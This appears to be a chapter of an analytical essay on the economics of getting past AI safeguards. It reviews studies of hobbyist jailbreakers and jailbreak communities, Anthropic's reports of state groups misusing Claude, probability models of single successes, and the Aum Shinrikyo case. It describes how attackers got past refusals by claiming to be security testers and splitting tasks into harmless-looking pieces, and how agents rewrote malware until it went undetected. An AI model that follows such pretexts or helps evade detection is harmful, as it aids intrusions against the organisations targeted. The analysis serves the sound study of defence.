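### Breaking models for fun

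For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers first approached the people who posted most about jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The group included professional testers, an artist, several academics and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Many interviewees also shared their screens to demonstrate an attack.

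Most of them attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. Many were also curious about what the models could do, or wanted to show the public that developers did not have the models under control. Some hoped for a job or an audience, and one had reached about 100,000 people by getting ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

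Unlike fraudsters, hobbyists enjoy the hours they spend on an attack. Some of the interviewees treated jailbreaking as a game, so a harder safeguard might attract them. Hobbyists are therefore likely to go for new and famous models, whether or not these are the easiest to break. Inie and colleagues observed that people published failures within hours of each major release.

All the interviewees said they meant no harm, but criminals were unlikely to volunteer for the study, and its recruitment method favoured people who shared their work openly. The study also covered a very small scene, and one participant thought that about a dozen people on Twitter were responsible for most of the activity.

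By the middle of 2024, many ordinary people had tried jailbreaking chatbots. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 351 had met a refusal, and 231 had tried to get round one. Since about a third of UK adults were regular users, this suggests that roughly one UK adult in ten had tried. Entertainment, testing the limits and wanting the information were about equally common motives. One respondent was writing a book and needed a gory scene. If a provider refuses more harmless requests to be safe, more people like this will probably try jailbreaking.

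Hobbyists also share what they find. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a count of 131 jailbreak communities on sites such as Reddit and the chat platform Discord. *PrompTrend* (2025) traced 42.9 percent of the jailbreaks it collected to Discord, where they appeared before anywhere else. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted for the best jailbreaks. A typical jailbreak there contained a blank for the user's request, so anyone could use it without understanding why it worked.

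This sharing can spare a criminal the cost of a jailbreak. In the earlier example of a $1,200 jailbreak, a fraudster who earned $1 per use and paid 14 cents per use for accounts broke even only if the jailbreak lasted 14 days. If a hobbyist publishes an equally good one, the fraudster pays only for accounts and profits from the first day.

Most published jailbreaks work poorly. In *PrompTrend*'s tests, attacks from Discord succeeded 2.8 percent of the time and attacks from Reddit 2.1 percent, so someone picking from Discord at random would need about 36 attempts on average. Votes and recommendations shorten the search. But providers read the same forums, and some of the people Inie and colleagues describe kept collections of attacks that developers used to find gaps in their own models. Publication therefore probably also shortens the time a jailbreak keeps working.

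Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for signs that users' attacks were getting more sophisticated. They worry that amateurs will start to copy better methods from researchers. In a sample drawn from over 2 million real conversations, some from hacking events, they found that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary chats. This agrees with the prediction that most people use simple tricks, but it is weaker evidence than the size of the dataset suggests, because a conversation counted as a successful jailbreak only if software rated both the user's messages and the model's replies as toxic. An extortionist who politely claimed to be a security tester would therefore have counted as a normal user.

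### What states do with a larger budget

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

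Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building an attack, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the job would otherwise have taken about ten people. The group first had to build the software that directed Claude, which Klein called the hardest part. Claude also invented some of its findings, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

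To get past the safeguards, the operators said they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations earlier that year had used much the same pretext. Most of the group's hacking tools were free and open to anyone.

Several outsiders doubted the account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for defenders to look for and had described only off-the-shelf techniques. Klein replied that the company had given the traces to its partners privately. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen questioned the 90 percent figure because a model that makes such errors needs people to correct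 it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, according to The Stack.

Claude's exact share of the work matters little for predicting which safeguards states will attack, and outsiders cannot check it. The attackers' choice of method matters more, and on that point Beaumont's complaint supports the economic forecast. A state-backed group could have paid for something better than free tools and a cover story, but it apparently didn't need to. Dan Tentler, a security executive quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. The attackers may not have needed to do that, since legitimate testers ask for the same help every day.

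A state has more to gain than a criminal, less to fear from the police and more time, so it can carry out attacks that a criminal can't. But its skilled people and secret exploits are still limited, which gives it good reason to save them for targets it can't breach without them.

A state must also count the cost of being discovered. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. There is a duller explanation. Suppose a ten-person team costs $100,000 and one operator with Claude costs $15,000, but the provider has an even chance of discovering the operator. If discovery would cost the state L in lost access and exposed methods, the two routes cost the same when

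15,000 + 0.5 × L = 100,000

so L is $170,000. The state does better with Claude when it stands to lose less than that, as it might when trying its luck with 30 organisations. It would use the team, or its own model, to protect a valuable source inside a rival's government. If states reason like this, AI providers will mostly see the operations that states can afford to lose.

The cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 look similar. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and relied chiefly on phishing that abused genuine sign-in pages. It used more laborious methods when it had to, such as breaking into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. Its AI agents also checked whether security products recognised its malware, and rewrote the malware until the products no longer did. This makes detection less effective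 as a defence, because part of its value was that it forced attackers to spend time and money on new tools.

The nearest thing to an exception is a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who used Claude to search for zero-day flaws in network equipment. One of their automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls this espionage but does not name a sponsor. Zero-days are normally expensive, though they may not have been for this group.

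A lone French-speaking activist also relied on cheap resources, spending a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys and getting into at least 14 of 42 targets. One method was to exploit, with Claude's help, a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The attacks led to a site where anyone could look up people connected with a political movement. No one would have predicted these victims from profit, but stolen keys were the predicted way to get access.

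None of these accounts mentions an expensive universal jailbreak, so they don't yet support the prediction that well-funded groups would develop them. States may be saving their jailbreaks, or using models that don't need one. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences also ran another model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not have seen what it did.

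Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and WDBO noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public when it released the 2026 report. Anthropic therefore had an interest in showing that its models were powerful and that it caught people who misused them. The cases are still useful evidence of what some state operators do, but nobody can tell from them how often states use commercial models or how often they succeed.

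### When one success is enough

A bank that stops 999 of 1,000 fraudsters can absorb the loss from the one who gets through, but someone trying to start an epidemic might need to succeed only once. In that case, the average attacker is a poor guide to the danger, and weakest-link reasoning applies again because the outcome depends on whoever gets furthest.

If N people try and each has an independent chance p of success, then

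chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1,000 people each have a 0.1 percent chance of defeating a safeguard, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63 percent, even though the safeguard has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each person.

| People who try | Chance of success for each | Chance of at least one success |
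|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

To bring the danger down to 1 percent, a defender would have to make each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The attempts may not be independent either, because many people can use the same public jailbreak. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody publishes a jailbreak that gives each of the 1,000 people a 1 percent chance of success, and that nobody can succeed without it. Each person's overall chance is still 0.1 percent. The chance of at least one success falls to about 10 percent, but if the jailbreak is published, about ten people can be expected to succeed. A hobbyist might publish a universal jailbreak like this for fun.

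### A cult with money but little skill

The best-documented group of this kind is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people by releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also had the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government, according to Bleek in *CNS Issue Brief*.

Money was not the group's main obstacle. In 1994 a senior member made eight trips to Russia with a $15 million budget, trying to buy a nuclear bomb, and failed. A $20,000 jailbreak would have used just over a thousandth of that budget. No plausible increase in the price of a jailbreak would have deterred a group like this.

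The cult's biological programme failed despite what *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) calls "impressive resources". Fox News reported that one member nearly drowned in a tank of the bacteria that make botulinum toxin but was otherwise unharmed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, studied the cult with colleagues who interviewed senior members in prison. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he explains that growing bacteria takes hands-on laboratory skill, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

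Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. The failures did delay it, and trial and error carries a risk of discovery. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, found that this risk disrupted the cult's work, but that the cult still managed to make a weapon. The weapon that worked was chemical. If safeguards on biology push such a group towards chemistry, that substitution may save many lives, because a nerve agent does not spread from person to person.

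The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, were the only other known attempt by a non-state attacker to make and spread a biological agent through the air. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who worked on anthrax. If so, the sender needed hardly any money, because the job provided the skill and the material.

Defenders of cost-raising measures reply that people who want mass harm also have limited skill, time and money. The two cases support this for skill, and partly for time. They give little reason to think money limits a rich group, though it could well stop a lone person who has none. They also leave out anyone who gave up early, so attackers of this kind may look more persistent than they are.

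Two attempts are also too few to show how likely the next one is to succeed. Neither caused mass deaths, but even if both were typical, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance of success is 78 percent.

A safeguard's effect also depends on whom it deters. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people are capable and each have a 0.9 percent chance of succeeding, while the other 900 each have a 0.01 percent chance. The chance of at least one success is again about 63 percent. A safeguard that makes all 900 less capable people give up lowers it only to about 60 percent. The provider could truthfully report that it had deterred nine in ten of the people who tried, even though the danger had barely changed.

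AI could make more people capable by supplying some of the skill that Aum lacked and shortening the trial and error. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guided rockets. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group hid the purpose of the work and split it over many sessions. When a test firing apparently failed, the group returned within hours to ask Claude why. Its aims were presumably military, but a group seeking mass harm would want the same kind of help. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

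For these attackers, the risk of discovery probably matters more than the price of a jailbreak. A fraudster loses $7 when the provider closes the account, but a group planning a massacre may be stopped altogether if the provider tells the police. Each refused request gives the provider another chance to notice the group, as long as someone reviews the pattern of requests and the group can't switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.
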